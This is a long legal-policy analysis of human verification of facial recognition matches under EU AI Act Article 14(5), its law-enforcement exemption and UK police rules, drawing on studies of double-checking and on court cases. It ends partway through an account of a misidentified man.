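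The gain depended on how close the two people were in ability. If they were about equally accurate, their average was usually more accurate than either person alone, but if one was much better, averaging often made the result worse than that person's own judgement. The same pattern appeared in a second test with 73 people and 84 pairs of photographs, and when the researchers paired a person with an algorithm.

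These results are encouraging, but they come from averaging people's judgements, and Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to confirm the match. Suppose one checker is certain that two photographs show the same person and the other thinks, without much confidence, that they do not. Their average would be "probably the same", but the club could not act because the second checker has not confirmed the match. Averaging can reduce both false matches and missed matches because it takes account of how sure each person is. Requiring two approvals reduces false matches but also rejects some true ones.

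The Act's version is safer in one way. An incompetent second checker can make an average less accurate, but if both checkers must approve, she cannot let through a false match that the first has rejected. But she can block true matches. A second checker who guesses at random would halve the number of innocent fans banned, from six to three, and also halve the number of offenders banned, from 72 to 36.

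The 2018 study found that combining one forensic examiner with the best algorithm gave more accurate results than combining two examiners, so if accuracy is the main aim, the second judgement need not come from a person. The second person required by Article 14(5) still has a purpose, because the algorithm's judgement is already included in the alert. But the finding suggests that a provider should consider how to combine all three judgements, rather than just having two people approve the algorithm's score.

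### Crews who watch automation

Pairs have done less well at monitoring a machine than at comparing faces. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that their other instruments contradicted.

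Having a partner can make each person less careful, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less than people who had sole responsibility.

In the football club example, loafing would cancel the benefit of a second checker if each checker passed about 55% of false matches, instead of the 30% that one passes working alone. Together they would pass about 30% (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30), and the club would ban six innocent fans, as it would with one checker. That is a large drop in care, but a checker who believes that her colleague will catch anything important has a reason to relax that much.

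Hospitals offer the closest everyday comparison, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1% of these doses got an independent check. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had done or calculated. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common where nurses chose to double-check, perhaps because they did so when something looked wrong.

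This is an observational study, so it cannot prove that the required checks had no effect. It is also weak evidence against independent checks, because hardly any of the checks were independent. But it does show that a two-person rule can fail to produce independent checks in a busy workplace. Two nurses took part, as the hospital required, but the second seldom worked out the dose for herself.

A difference in how people worked together helps reconcile the studies of faces and of automation. In the face-matching data that Phillips and colleagues reanalysed, each person had to rate every pair without knowing the other's rating. The aviation crews shared a task, could see the same automation and could leave work to each other. Article 14(5) could lead to either arrangement, depending on how an organisation implements it.

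### When a second person adds something

The most important condition is that the second checker decides before learning the first one's answer. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) describes experiments in which earlier decisions about identity changed how volunteers judged whether two faces matched. It also describes experiments in which on-screen labels made people more accurate when the labels were right and less accurate when they were wrong. A second checker who sees "approved by J. Smith" beside a false match is in the same position as the people who saw a wrong label.

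A second checker who receives only the matches the first checker approved knows his decision on each one, even if the software hides his name and comments. Suppose he checks 100 alerts and approves 78 (72 true and six false). To hide his decisions from her, the club has to send her the 22 he rejected as well. That raises the total from 178 checks to 200, about 12% more work, which is a small increase for a real second opinion. The club can also hide the algorithm's confidence score from her until she has decided.

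The word "separately" in Article 14(5) arguably requires the second person to check the match without seeing the first person's decision. Two people who look at a match together, or one who endorses the other's view, may not have verified it separately. But the word could also mean only that each person must make and record their own check. That reading fits better with the recital, under which automatic log entries could be a sufficient record. A regulator could easily find a breach if the second checker never opened the photographs. It would find it harder to penalise a club whose second checker examined them properly but could see that the first had approved the match.

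It also helps if the second checker has different information. Studying the same two photographs for longer won't reliably separate the five lookalikes. If the club's ticket records show the second checker that four of the five were not in the stadium that day, the expected number of wrongful bans falls from 4.2 to about one. A view from another camera could reveal a tattoo or scar, which an algorithm may ignore.

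The AI Act does not require different information. It does require both people to have "competence", so someone could argue that a competent checker would ask for the ticket records. That argument is rather weak if the provider's software displays only two faces and two buttons.

Rank matters because people find it awkward to contradict the boss. If the head of security approves a match and then asks a trainee to confirm it, the trainee has good reason to agree. The requirement that both people have the necessary authority helps, because someone who is not really free to refuse lacks that authority. But the Act does not prevent a club from pairing a manager with her own assistant. The simplest solution is to hide each person's answer until both have decided, so that the trainee cannot defer to the boss. Using checkers from two organisations, as Recital 73 permits, would also work if neither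 organisation depends on the other for business.

The two should not be under the same time pressure either. A club that identifies people after a game can wait until Monday. If it used live cameras to remove people during the game, both checkers might have a minute before the person disappeared into the crowd, and both would be tempted to take the same shortcut and trust the alert. The deployer's duty to support its overseers is a reason to give them more time. Recital 73 warns only against unnecessary delay, and time to look at two photographs is plainly necessary.

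The wording therefore requires two people with training and authority, but it does not clearly require a blind check or address whether the two people should have different information. The guidance has not filled these gaps. AESIA tells organisations to include a procedure for separate verification in their governance arrangements, but its section on biometric identification does not explain how to tell whether the two checks are independent. The Commission's planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements could settle the matter by stating that neither checker may see the other's answer before giving their own.

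Without such a sentence, an organisation could repeat Uber's mistake. Uber had two reviewers, but they did not satisfy the Amsterdam Court of Appeal because the company could not show what either had contributed.

### Whether other decisions should need two people

Recital 73 bases Article 14(5) on the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for people. That reason applies well beyond biometrics. A false accusation of benefit fraud or the permanent loss of a driver's account can also have significant consequences, but neither the AI Act nor the UK GDPR generally requires a second person to confirm such decisions.

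But extending the rule to every high-risk system would often waste reviewers' time. The retailer's hiring manager, for example, can read 100 rejected applications in her ten hours. If a tenth of the rejections are wrong and she catches 70% of those, she will correct seven. If two managers shared the ten hours and both had to read each application, they would get through only 50. Even if what one missed had no bearing on what the other missed, and either could overturn a rejection alone, they would correct between four and five. While most rejected applications go unread, a second manager should read new ones instead of rereading her colleague's.

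The second person checking a biometric match also has a factual question to answer, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. By contrast, two managers who disagree about an applicant may both have a reasonable view, so their disagreement does not necessarily mean that one has made a mistake. Requiring two loan officers to approve every refusal would reduce wrongful refusals, but it would also produce more loans to people who cannot repay them, which can hurt the borrower as well as the bank.

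The case for a second person is strongest where an organisation makes few decisions of a given kind, a mistake does serious harm that is hard to undo, and there is a fact to establish. Permanent deactivation for fraud fits this description well. A one-hour second review of each of the 126 European drivers Uber says it deactivated over low ratings in 2021 would have taken one person just over three weeks. For a decision like this, the rule should apply only to the outcome that harms the driver. Requiring two people to agree before Uber restores an account would double the work and make innocent drivers wait longer.

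An accusation of benefit fraud is another good candidate because the second official could check different evidence. The first might look at the bank records that triggered the alert while the second asks the claimant about them. A routine benefit calculation is a poor candidate because an official who finds an error in the formula can correct thousands of cases at once, and a second signature on each would add almost nothing.

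An organisation can test whether a second reviewer is worth having without waiting for a law to require one. It can give the files with planted errors that it already uses to test its reviewers to one reviewer, to two who cannot see each other's answers, and to two who work in sequence. If the pair working in sequence catches hardly more errors than the single reviewer, the second reviewer's time would be more useful elsewhere.

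## What the law enforcement exemption removes and what remains

The second sentence of Article 14(5) exempts systems used for law enforcement, border control, migration or asylum from the rule that two people must confirm an identification, but only where EU or national law treats that rule as disproportionate. Where the exemption applies, a police force that identifies a suspect from camera footage may need only one person to confirm the match, while a football club that identifies a fan in the same way will still need two.

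### Who can set the rule aside

The exemption applies only where EU or national law provides for it. Otherwise, police and border officers need two confirmations, like everyone else. Neither a police chief nor the company that supplies the software can waive this requirement.

Article 14(5) does not specify what kind of law can set the rule aside. An act of parliament clearly can, and a ministerial regulation probably can if parliament has delegated the power. An internal police instruction probably cannot, because the police could rewrite it at any time and the public might never see it. For an EU agency such as Europol, the relevant law would presumably be the EU regulation that governs the agency or the database it searches.

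Article 14(5) does not expressly require a law to name the rule it sets aside, so a government might also argue that an existing law already sets it aside. For example, if a police act from 2015 lets a single officer arrest someone on reasonable suspicion, a minister could claim that the act treats a second opinion as unnecessary. The argument is weak, because the parliament of 2015 cannot have considered whether a rule from 2024 was disproportionate.

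The AI Act does not define "disproportionate" here either. In EU law, a requirement is generally disproportionate if it goes further than its purpose needs or if its burdens outweigh its benefits. A state could fairly easily defend an exemption for remote posts with one officer on duty at night. It would find it harder to defend one for every police search, since it would have to explain why requiring a second check of week-old footage in a fully staffed headquarters is disproportionate. Courts might still give legislators considerable freedom, because Article 14(5) leaves the assessment to EU or national law.

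Finding out which states have used the exemption is also difficult. A state that permits live facial recognition under Article 5 must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them, but Article 14(5) imposes no such duty. Anyone who wants a list has to search the police, border and asylum legislation of all 27 member states, and the list could change before the rule applies in December 2027.

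The exemption depends on what the system is used for. The Act's definition of law enforcement covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf, so a football club that searches for a face at the police's request might be exempt, but a club that does so to ban a fan for its own reasons is not.

### How the exemption grew in 2022

The exemption came from the Council, where member state governments negotiate EU laws. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a draft that the French presidency circulated on 13 January, made the two-person rule stricter. It added the word "separately" to ensure effective human oversight of biometric identification.

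The second full draft, from July, still had no exemption. Governments had until 2 September to comment on it, using the Council of the European Union's form, *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The Council's draft of 23 September added an exemption, but only for border control.

Less than four weeks later, on 19 October, the Council of the European Union's fourth draft extended it to law enforcement, migration and asylum. The accompanying note lists this among the main changes and gives no reason for it. The same draft removed many police and migration systems from the public register of high-risk AI. (The final Act puts them in a section of the register that the public cannot see.)

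The governments agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, said this text significantly narrowed the Commission's original proposal, in particular by exempting police and migration authorities from requirements for high-risk systems.

The final Act keeps the October exemption almost word for word. The main improvement to Article 14(5) is that the two people who confirm a match must now have the necessary competence, training and authority, but this helps only where the two-person rule applies. Recital 73 gives the "specificities" of the exempted areas as the reason for the exemption. It does not define them, so a national parliament that wants to judge whether the rule is disproportionate has to identify the problem itself.

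### How much of the rule the exemption can cover

Police and border authorities are probably the main lawful users of remote biometric identification. They hold large collections of photographs and have legal powers to search them. Europol is upgrading its facial recognition systems, according to *Cop out*, Statewatch's report on the Act's security exemptions. Private organisations have more trouble finding a legal basis for using it. For example, the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument that a third party's interest in fighting crime could justify processing biometric data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

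These authorities can also do the most harm with a wrong match, because an arrest is far more serious than a football ban. If every state used the exemption in full, the rule would still cover a broadcaster that labels ministers in its archive, but not an officer who detains someone on the basis of a match.

How much protection the exemption removes therefore depends on national parliaments. A state that exempts only small border posts keeps most of it, but if a state exempts all police and border searches, the rule applies in few cases.

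### What still applies to police and border matches

A national law that uses the exemption sets aside only the two-person check. The table lists the other rules that concern human checks.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(1) to (4) and 26(2) | Any high-risk system | A system that people can understand, override and stop, and trained overseers with the authority to do so |
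| AI Act, Article 5 | Live identification in public places for law enforcement | Authorisation for each use, and no adverse legal decision based solely on the output |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Searches of recorded images | Authorisation for some searches, and no adverse legal decision based solely on the output |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Decisions by police and other authorities for law enforcement purposes | No solely automated decision with serious effects, unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards |

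Article 5 is the strictest of these. It bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that these exceptions apply only in states that have passed a law permitting them.

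Even then, a court or an independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. In an emergency the police can begin first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and explain why they could not ask earlier. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, if the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data, including any matches. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

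Prior authorisation is a substantial safeguard against unnecessary surveillance, but it does little to catch false matches. A judge who authorises cameras at a railway station cannot know that the system will later mistake a commuter for the suspect.

Article 26(10) sets looser rules for recorded footage. To search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, the police must get approval beforehand or request it within 48 hours. An administrative authority can give this approval. Article 26(10) does not require that authority to be independent, but its decisions must be binding and open to review by a court. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat of one or a specific missing person. According to the text published by the European Commission, the police must record each search in the police file and report on their searches every year to the market surveillance and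 data protection authorities.

The authorisation duty does not cover the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if the police rely on objective facts linked to the offence. A detective who compares a burglar's face from a shop's camera with a million custody photographs may therefore need no approval. Misidentifying a lookalike is a serious danger in this kind of search, because the detective starts with no suspect and the software looks for the most similar face among a million people.

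The Law Enforcement Directive is the data protection law for police work, which the GDPR does not cover. Its Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. This is broader in one way than the AI Act's two bans, which cover only adverse legal effects. A month of surveillance, for example, might significantly affect someone without changing their legal position. But a state can authorise such decisions under Article 11 if its law provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention, while the AI Act's bans have no such exception.

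Article 5 of the Act does not apply to live identification at a border, because the recitals exclude border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces". Article 26(10) does not apply either, because it covers only searches of material recorded earlier. Article 11 of the Directive still applies if the border police are looking for wanted criminals, while Article 22 of the GDPR normally applies if they are checking someone's right to enter the country. Neither Article 11 nor Article 22 requires a judge's approval or a second officer.

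The two-person rule may not cover some searches at borders and police stations. For example, an officer might stop someone who cannot prove his identity and photograph him to search a database. The AI Act does not require prior authorisation for such identity checks, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the person agrees to pose for the photograph, the search may not count as remote under Recital 17 of the Act.

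### Why one officer can satisfy a ban on automated decisions

A decision to arrest is not solely automated if one officer examines the match carefully and has the power to reject it, even without a colleague's agreement. The officer must exercise some judgement, because a court that followed the reasoning in the Uber case would treat an approval after two seconds as purely symbolic.

The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the Commission's guidelines on live identification appears to go further by connecting the ban on decisions based solely on the output with the requirement that two people confirm a match, but it does not mention the exemption. If "not solely" always meant two people, no national law could apply the exemption to a live police search that led to an arrest, even though Article 14(5) allows exemptions for law enforcement generally. The better view is that the ban requires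 a real human decision, and Article 14(5) separately requires a second person unless a law has removed that requirement.

The AI Act prohibits decisions "based solely on the output", and an officer who only compares the two photographs in an alert has arguably considered only the output. On this strict reading, she would also need other evidence before an arrest, such as a fingerprint or a witness who places the suspect at the scene. Two officers who looked only at the photographs would also fail this test.

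A second officer and a second kind of evidence protect suspects against different errors. Fingerprints can clear a suspect who looks so much like the offender that any officer would confuse them. A second officer can notice a scar that the first one overlooked, even when the police have only photographs. A suspect is safest with both, but under the exemption he can't be sure of either because the strict reading is unsettled.

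It is also unclear whether one person must still confirm each match when the exemption applies. The September 2022 draft set aside "the requirement for a separate verification", and the October draft added the words "by at least two natural persons". The added words could mean only the second person is optional. But Article 14(5) never separately requires one person to confirm a match, so a government could argue that no such duty remains once the two-person rule no longer applies.

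The ban on decisions based solely on the output covers arrests, so this uncertainty matters more for smaller steps. Sending a patrol to question a man at home probably has no adverse legal effect, so the police might do it without anyone having looked at the match. The two-person rule covers every action based on an identification, so it would have required both officers to confirm the match first.

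The exemption may also weaken record-keeping. The Act requires these systems to log who took part in the verification "as referred to in Article 14(5)". If no verification under that article takes place, a supplier could argue that its system does not have to log the name of the single officer who checked the result. A police force should insist on the log anyway, because without it the force could not prove later that anyone had checked the result.

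### One officer at a border post at night

Suppose one officer is on duty at night at a small road crossing on the EU's external border. A camera above the lane photographs the people in each car and compares their faces with photographs of wanted criminals. It flags a passenger as a man wanted for armed robbery, but the passenger is a plumber who looks like him. The plumber took no active part in the search, so this is remote biometric identification.

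Under the two-person rule, the officer compares the photographs and thinks they show the same man. She sends them to a colleague in a regional control room without giving her opinion. She cannot detain the plumber while she waits, because that would be acting on an identification only one person has confirmed. But she can do the passport check she does for every traveller, which takes a few minutes. At 2:16 her colleague replies that the ears are different. The passport is in order, and the plumber drives home without knowing that his photograph was compared with another.

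Under the rule, if nobody answered in the control room, the officer would have to let the passenger go after the ordinary checks, even if he really was the robber. She could hold him only for some other reason, such as a forged passport.

Now suppose national law allows a single officer to confirm matches at posts like hers. She compares the same photographs and makes the same mistake. The name on the passport differs from the one on the wanted list, but she suspects the passport is forged and detains the plumber at 2:15. The fingerprint office opens at 8:00 and clears him, and he leaves at 8:40 after almost six and a half hours in detention.

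The officer has probably done nothing unlawful. She was trained, she could have rejected the match, and she considered the passport as well as the photographs, so the decision was not solely automated. The plumber lost a night because she was wrong, despite being careful, and nobody else checked the match. A close lookalike might have fooled a second officer too, but a second check would have given him another chance.

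A better law for this post would let the officer hold a passenger for up to half an hour while she gets a second opinion, but not arrest him or refuse him entry without one. The robber could not drive away just because a colleague was slow to answer, and the plumber would be delayed by 30 minutes at most. Article 14(5) seems to allow such a law, because a state that can drop the whole requirement where it is disproportionate can presumably drop part of it.

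### Urgency, staffing and later checks

The speed of police work is a good argument for the exemption when officers act on live matches in an emergency, but a much weaker one for recorded footage. A man whom a camera identifies as an armed suspect may leave a station within two minutes, and the police cannot always wait for two people to study his face. Recorded footage is often days old before anyone searches it, and the Act gives the police 48 hours to request authorisation for some of those searches, so a few more minutes for a colleague to look at two photographs will seldom matter.

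The two-person rule also leaves the police free to act on other grounds. If officers see the man carrying a gun, they can stop him whatever the software has found.

Staffing is a real problem at a post with one officer, but the second person can work elsewhere. Recital 73 allows the two people to work for different organisations. If 20 border posts each receive three alerts a night and a second check takes four minutes, the 60 checks take four hours, which one person in a control room could do in a single shift. Two alerts may sometimes arrive together, and someone must cover for illness, but this is far cheaper than putting a second officer at every post. The staffing argument for an exemption would be stronger for a state with poor communications at its borders or a system that produces thousands of alerts a night, although such a system would probably need a better algorithm first.

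The third argument is that criminal procedure already provides later checks. After an arrest, a suspect can speak to a lawyer, and a prosecutor and a judge will examine the evidence if the case continues. These people can consider much more than two photographs, so they may be better than a second officer at preventing a wrongful conviction.

However, these later checks begin after the suspect has lost his liberty. The plumber never goes before a judge, because the police release him in the morning. The checks can also fail to correct the first mistake, as in Detroit, where officers investigated after a false match and still arrested the wrong man. And the argument hardly applies outside criminal cases. A traveller turned away at the border has no trial at which someone will re-examine the match, and an appeal from abroad may come too late to help.

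### Liberty, secrecy and unequal errors

The best argument against the exemption is that it removes a check where mistakes are most serious. A broadcaster can correct a wrong label, but the night the plumber lost can't be restored. Missed matches can be serious too. A second officer who wrongly rejects a true match may let a violent man go, and Article 14(5) gives a doubtful "no" the same weight as a confident one. This supports a special procedure for disagreements about dangerous suspects, such as an immediate call to a trained face examiner, but not giving up the second opinion in ordinary cases.

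Critics also object to secrecy. EDRi argues that the Act creates a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities. The public cannot see police systems in the EU's register. The annual reports on searches of recorded footage go to regulators, may combine several deployments, and leave out sensitive operational data. Residents may therefore be unable to find out how often their local police act on false matches.

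The police can reasonably keep camera locations secret, because a suspect who knows them can avoid the cameras. But knowing how many matches are false, or that two officers check each match, would not help him. Adding a second officer would not make the police more open, so the objection to police secrecy is mainly a reason to publish the figures. Secrecy also matters to the exemption, because when outsiders cannot find mistakes, the police depend more on colleagues to find them.

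Ibsais (2025) argues in a law journal that the exemptions for border control may worsen discrimination against refugees and asylum seekers. The argument is legal, and the article does not measure error rates. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission accepts in its guidelines on live identification that technical failures can have discriminatory effects related to ethnicity, sex, age or disability.

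A second officer can reduce this harm but not remove it. Suppose a system produces 100 false alerts a year about one ethnic group and 20 about another group of the same size. If one officer wrongly approves 30% of them, she detains 30 innocent people from the first group and six from the second. If a colleague with the same error rate independently checked her approvals, those numbers would fall to nine and about two, but people in the first group would still face five times the risk. The second check would help less if both officers found it hard to tell the first group's faces apart.

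A state worried about unequal errors should therefore test and improve the algorithm first. But until it does, the exemption removes the most protection from the people the software is most often wrong about. At borders, many of them are foreigners who do not speak the local language and will have trouble complaining.

Together, these arguments support a narrow exemption for live matches when no second person is available, with a second check as soon as possible afterwards. They give little support to exempting recorded footage.

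### Systems that the authorities already use

The two-person rule will start late for many authorities, even without an exemption. The start date of 2 December 2027 also applies to biometric and migration systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. But if a public authority's system is already on the market by then, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply unless the system is substantially modified, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

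A police force that bought a face recognition system in 2026 and leaves it unchanged could therefore let a single officer confirm matches until August 2030, whatever national law provides. That is two years and eight months after the rule begins for new systems. The rules for recorded footage in Article 26(10) are also delayed, so the force would not need the authorisation they require during this period. Forces that replace their matching algorithm after December 2027 may have to comply sooner if regulators treat the replacement as a substantial modification.

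The AI components of the EU's large border, visa and asylum databases may have longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until the end of 2030 if they were in use before 2 August 2027.

These delays do not affect Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, or the Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2018. Until the two-person rule applies to an older system, police using it still cannot arrest someone solely because the software found a match, unless a national law with safeguards allows it. The force can also use the time to compare how well one officer and two officers detect planted false matches, which would give its parliament some evidence on whether the rule is disproportionate.

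## How UK police rules treat a human check on facial recognition

UK law has no equivalent of the EU's two-person rule. British police use live facial recognition to look for wanted people as they walk past a camera, and retrospective facial recognition to identify people from recorded images. They describe the human check as an essential safeguard for both, but their policies usually let one trained person decide whether two faces match.

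### The data protection rules for police

Article 22A of the UK GDPR does not apply when the police use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, carry out criminal penalties or protect public security. Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* applies instead. Which rules apply depends on the purpose as well as the organisation, so a police force that uses software to sort job applications must follow Article 22A, as must a supermarket that uses facial recognition to spot shoplifters.

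Since 5 February 2026, Part 3 has had its own rules on automated decisions, in sections 50A to 50D. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22A uses the same test, and the extent of profiling is relevant under both.

Under section 50A, a decision is significant only if it has an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect on the person. Article 22A does not contain the word "adverse", so it can cover a loan approval as well as a refusal. If police software removes a man from a list of suspects, it has not taken a significant decision about him under section 50A. A victim who objects would have to show that the software had also taken a decision about her that harmed her.

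Under section 50B, software alone may not take a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or the law requires or authorises the decision. Sensitive data include facial biometrics used to identify someone. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, accepts that consent is impractical for retrospective searches, so for these it needs either a law that lets software decide or a person who actually makes the decision.

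Section 50B does not specify whether "law" means legislation. The Met uses facial recognition under its common law powers, and a force could argue that these also authorise automated decisions. That argument seems weak, because a power to use facial recognition does not obviously include a power to automate decisions about whom to arrest. Still, section 50B is looser than Article 22B, which also requires a substantial public interest.

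### When the police can withhold the safeguards

Section 50C gives people the same four safeguards as Article 22C, but the police may withhold them if this is necessary for one of five reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure
- to avoid harming the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the carrying out of criminal penalties
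- to protect public security
- to safeguard national security
- to protect other people's rights and freedoms.

The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

Suppose software analyses number-plate records overnight and places a woman under surveillance because her car was near three burglaries. The police can keep the decision secret because she might destroy evidence if she knew, but an officer has to reconsider it, probably that morning if one is on duty.

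This review differs from human intervention under Article 22C because the woman cannot ask for it or contribute to it. She might have lent the car to her cousin, but the officer won't hear this from her. A careful officer would look for other explanations and record each check. Otherwise the force would have as little evidence of a real review as Uber had in Amsterdam.

The exemption also has to be "required", so it should end when secrecy no longer serves a purpose. Once detectives have questioned the woman about the burglaries, they will find it harder to justify hiding that software selected her.

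The police do not need this exemption for a face match that an officer has properly checked. Section 50A, like the EU's ban on automated decisions, does not require a second officer to check the match. But section 50D gives ministers the same power as Article 22D to declare when human involvement is meaningful. They could use it to specify that one officer's confirmation of a face match is not enough for an arrest, which would be close to a two-person rule.

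### Who checks a live alert

In a live deployment, the software compares passing faces with a watchlist. A trained operator monitors the camera feed, and the software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case about the Met. If the software finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether they show the same person, according to the government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025).

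The officer then has to decide whether to approach the person and, after that, whether to do anything more. Evidence published by UK Parliament describes these as successive decisions, and they involve different kinds of judgement. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (May 2026) described a deployment at Victoria, where an alert reached an officer in a control van. Officers nearby stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned restrictions a court had imposed on him, not an arrest warrant. A match can be correct even when there is no reason to arrest the person.

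Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document V1.0* describes the check most precisely, and uses the same terms as police forces and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. It calls the check "adjudication". An "engagement officer" assesses the live facial recognition (LFR) alert, "supported, as needed, by the LFR operator", and decides whether to engage further.

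Two people may therefore see the same alert, but this definition does not require both to agree. Their opinions may not be independent either, since the operator may tell the officer over the radio that the match looks good.

The Met plans to put static cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Officers will monitor them remotely, Computer Weekly reports, although the cameras will operate only when other officers are present. The officer who studies the images may be miles from the officer who makes the stop. A match could get two separate checks if both officers compare the photographs independently, but only one if the remote officer simply tells a colleague to stop someone.

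The national Surveillance Camera Code of Practice requires human intervention before police use a computerised match to stop or arrest someone, as a member of the public pointed out in a request to the Metropolitan Police (*Freedom of information request reference no* 01.FOI.24.037034). One officer's check can meet this requirement.

### Who checks a retrospective search

A detective who has a burglar's face on camera can ask the Metropolitan Police to search for it among images the force already holds. According to the force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, the software gives each comparison a similarity score and ranks the possible matches. A trained user then decides whether any is a "viable match" and, if so, whether to send it to the investigating officer.

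The user must write a report identifying the facial features that support or count against the match and anything that affects confidence in it, such as the age of a photograph. This is a much better record than a click on "confirm". But the user also sees the score and ranking, which may sway her even though her training warns her not to assume that a possible match is correct.

A second person gets involved only in some cases. The Met says a user should seek peer review from a specialist team when there are concerns about accuracy, for example because the image is poor, or when the effect on privacy is high. This makes sense for blurred pictures, but it could miss a close lookalike in a clear one, because the user would have no particular doubt about the match and so no reason to ask a colleague.

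A viable match is only an intelligence lead, and the Met's policy does not allow an arrest, search or detention based on it alone. The investigating officer has to find proper grounds. A specialist can also compare the faces as evidence for court, but that service is available after charge, by which time an innocent person may already have been held overnight.

A case the Met presents as a success shows how much can depend on the first comparison. A man exposed himself to a family outside their home, and the police had camera footage but no forensic evidence or obvious suspect. Facial recognition produced a name, which led to an arrest and a conviction. In such a case, investigators can interview the suspect, look for the clothes in the footage or ask the family to identify him, but until they do, they are relying on one trained person's view that two faces match.

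The Met reports that in a National Physical Laboratory test, its retrospective system put the correct person at the top of the list every time, for all demographic groups. That is an excellent result, but it measures what happens when the right person is in the database. If the police have never photographed the burglar, every face on the list is wrong, and the user has to reject them all. The test gives little indication of how often users will do so.

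All UK forces also use a less reliable tool, the face search in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the ICO disclosed that it had only just learned of historical bias in the database's algorithm. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The Home Office has since tested a replacement, which forces can start to introduce in 2027.

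### What the courts have said about the human check

In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal did not accept that a human check was enough to meet the public sector equality duty. Under this duty, public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. The force argued that an officer reviewed every possible match before anyone acted on it. The court said that humans also make mistakes, particularly when they identify people. The duty also required the force to investigate the risk of discrimination, and it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased.

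Under *Bridges*, a police force has to test its facial recognition system, even though a human check may catch some of a biased system's mistakes. The court did not decide that one officer is too few for that check, and the force would still have lost with two. The court also found that the force's policy gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras.

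The Met won a similar case on 21 April 2026. Shaun Thompson, whom its cameras had misidentified, and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch argued that the Met's September 2024 policy also left too much to individual officers. The High Court disagreed, because the policy limits deployments to three kinds of use and has detailed rules on watchlists, locations and authorisation.

The judgment does little to settle how good the human check must be. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty or argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) also thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. A future claimant could still use *Bridges* to argue that a force has relied on its officers to correct a bias it never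 measured. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the ruling, that the claimants planned to appeal.

### Alerts, false alerts and arrests

Published figures cover different periods and count different things, so they cannot be combined into one error rate. The first row comes from the Met's annual report on live facial recognition, the second from The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*, the third and fourth from the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), and the last from the Met's data protection assessment.

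| Use | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Met, live | Year to September 2025 | 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false; 962 arrests |
| Met, live | From 2024 to April 2026 | 2,100 arrests |
| Croydon pilot of static cameras | October 2025 to March 2026 | 173 arrests |
| Notting Hill Carnival | 2026 | 86 registered sex offenders stopped, 7 arrested |
| Met, retrospective | January to June 2025 | 7,745 searches; 3,147 matches sent to investigators |

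The Met scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and about 0.0003% of them produced a false alert. For an officer who has just received an alert, the share of alerts that were false is more useful: ten in 2,077, or about one in 200. Both rates are low, but eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to show how much of this was due to the software, the watchlists or chance.

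South Wales Police has said that live facial recognition has never led it to make a wrongful arrest and has produced no false alerts for several years, according to Computer Weekly.

The retrospective figures are harder to judge. About 41% of searches produced a match that the user considered viable, but the Met's assessment does not give the number of these matches that investigators later found to be wrong, which would show how well its users compare faces.

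### Three people the checks failed

Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that supports young people. On 23 February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

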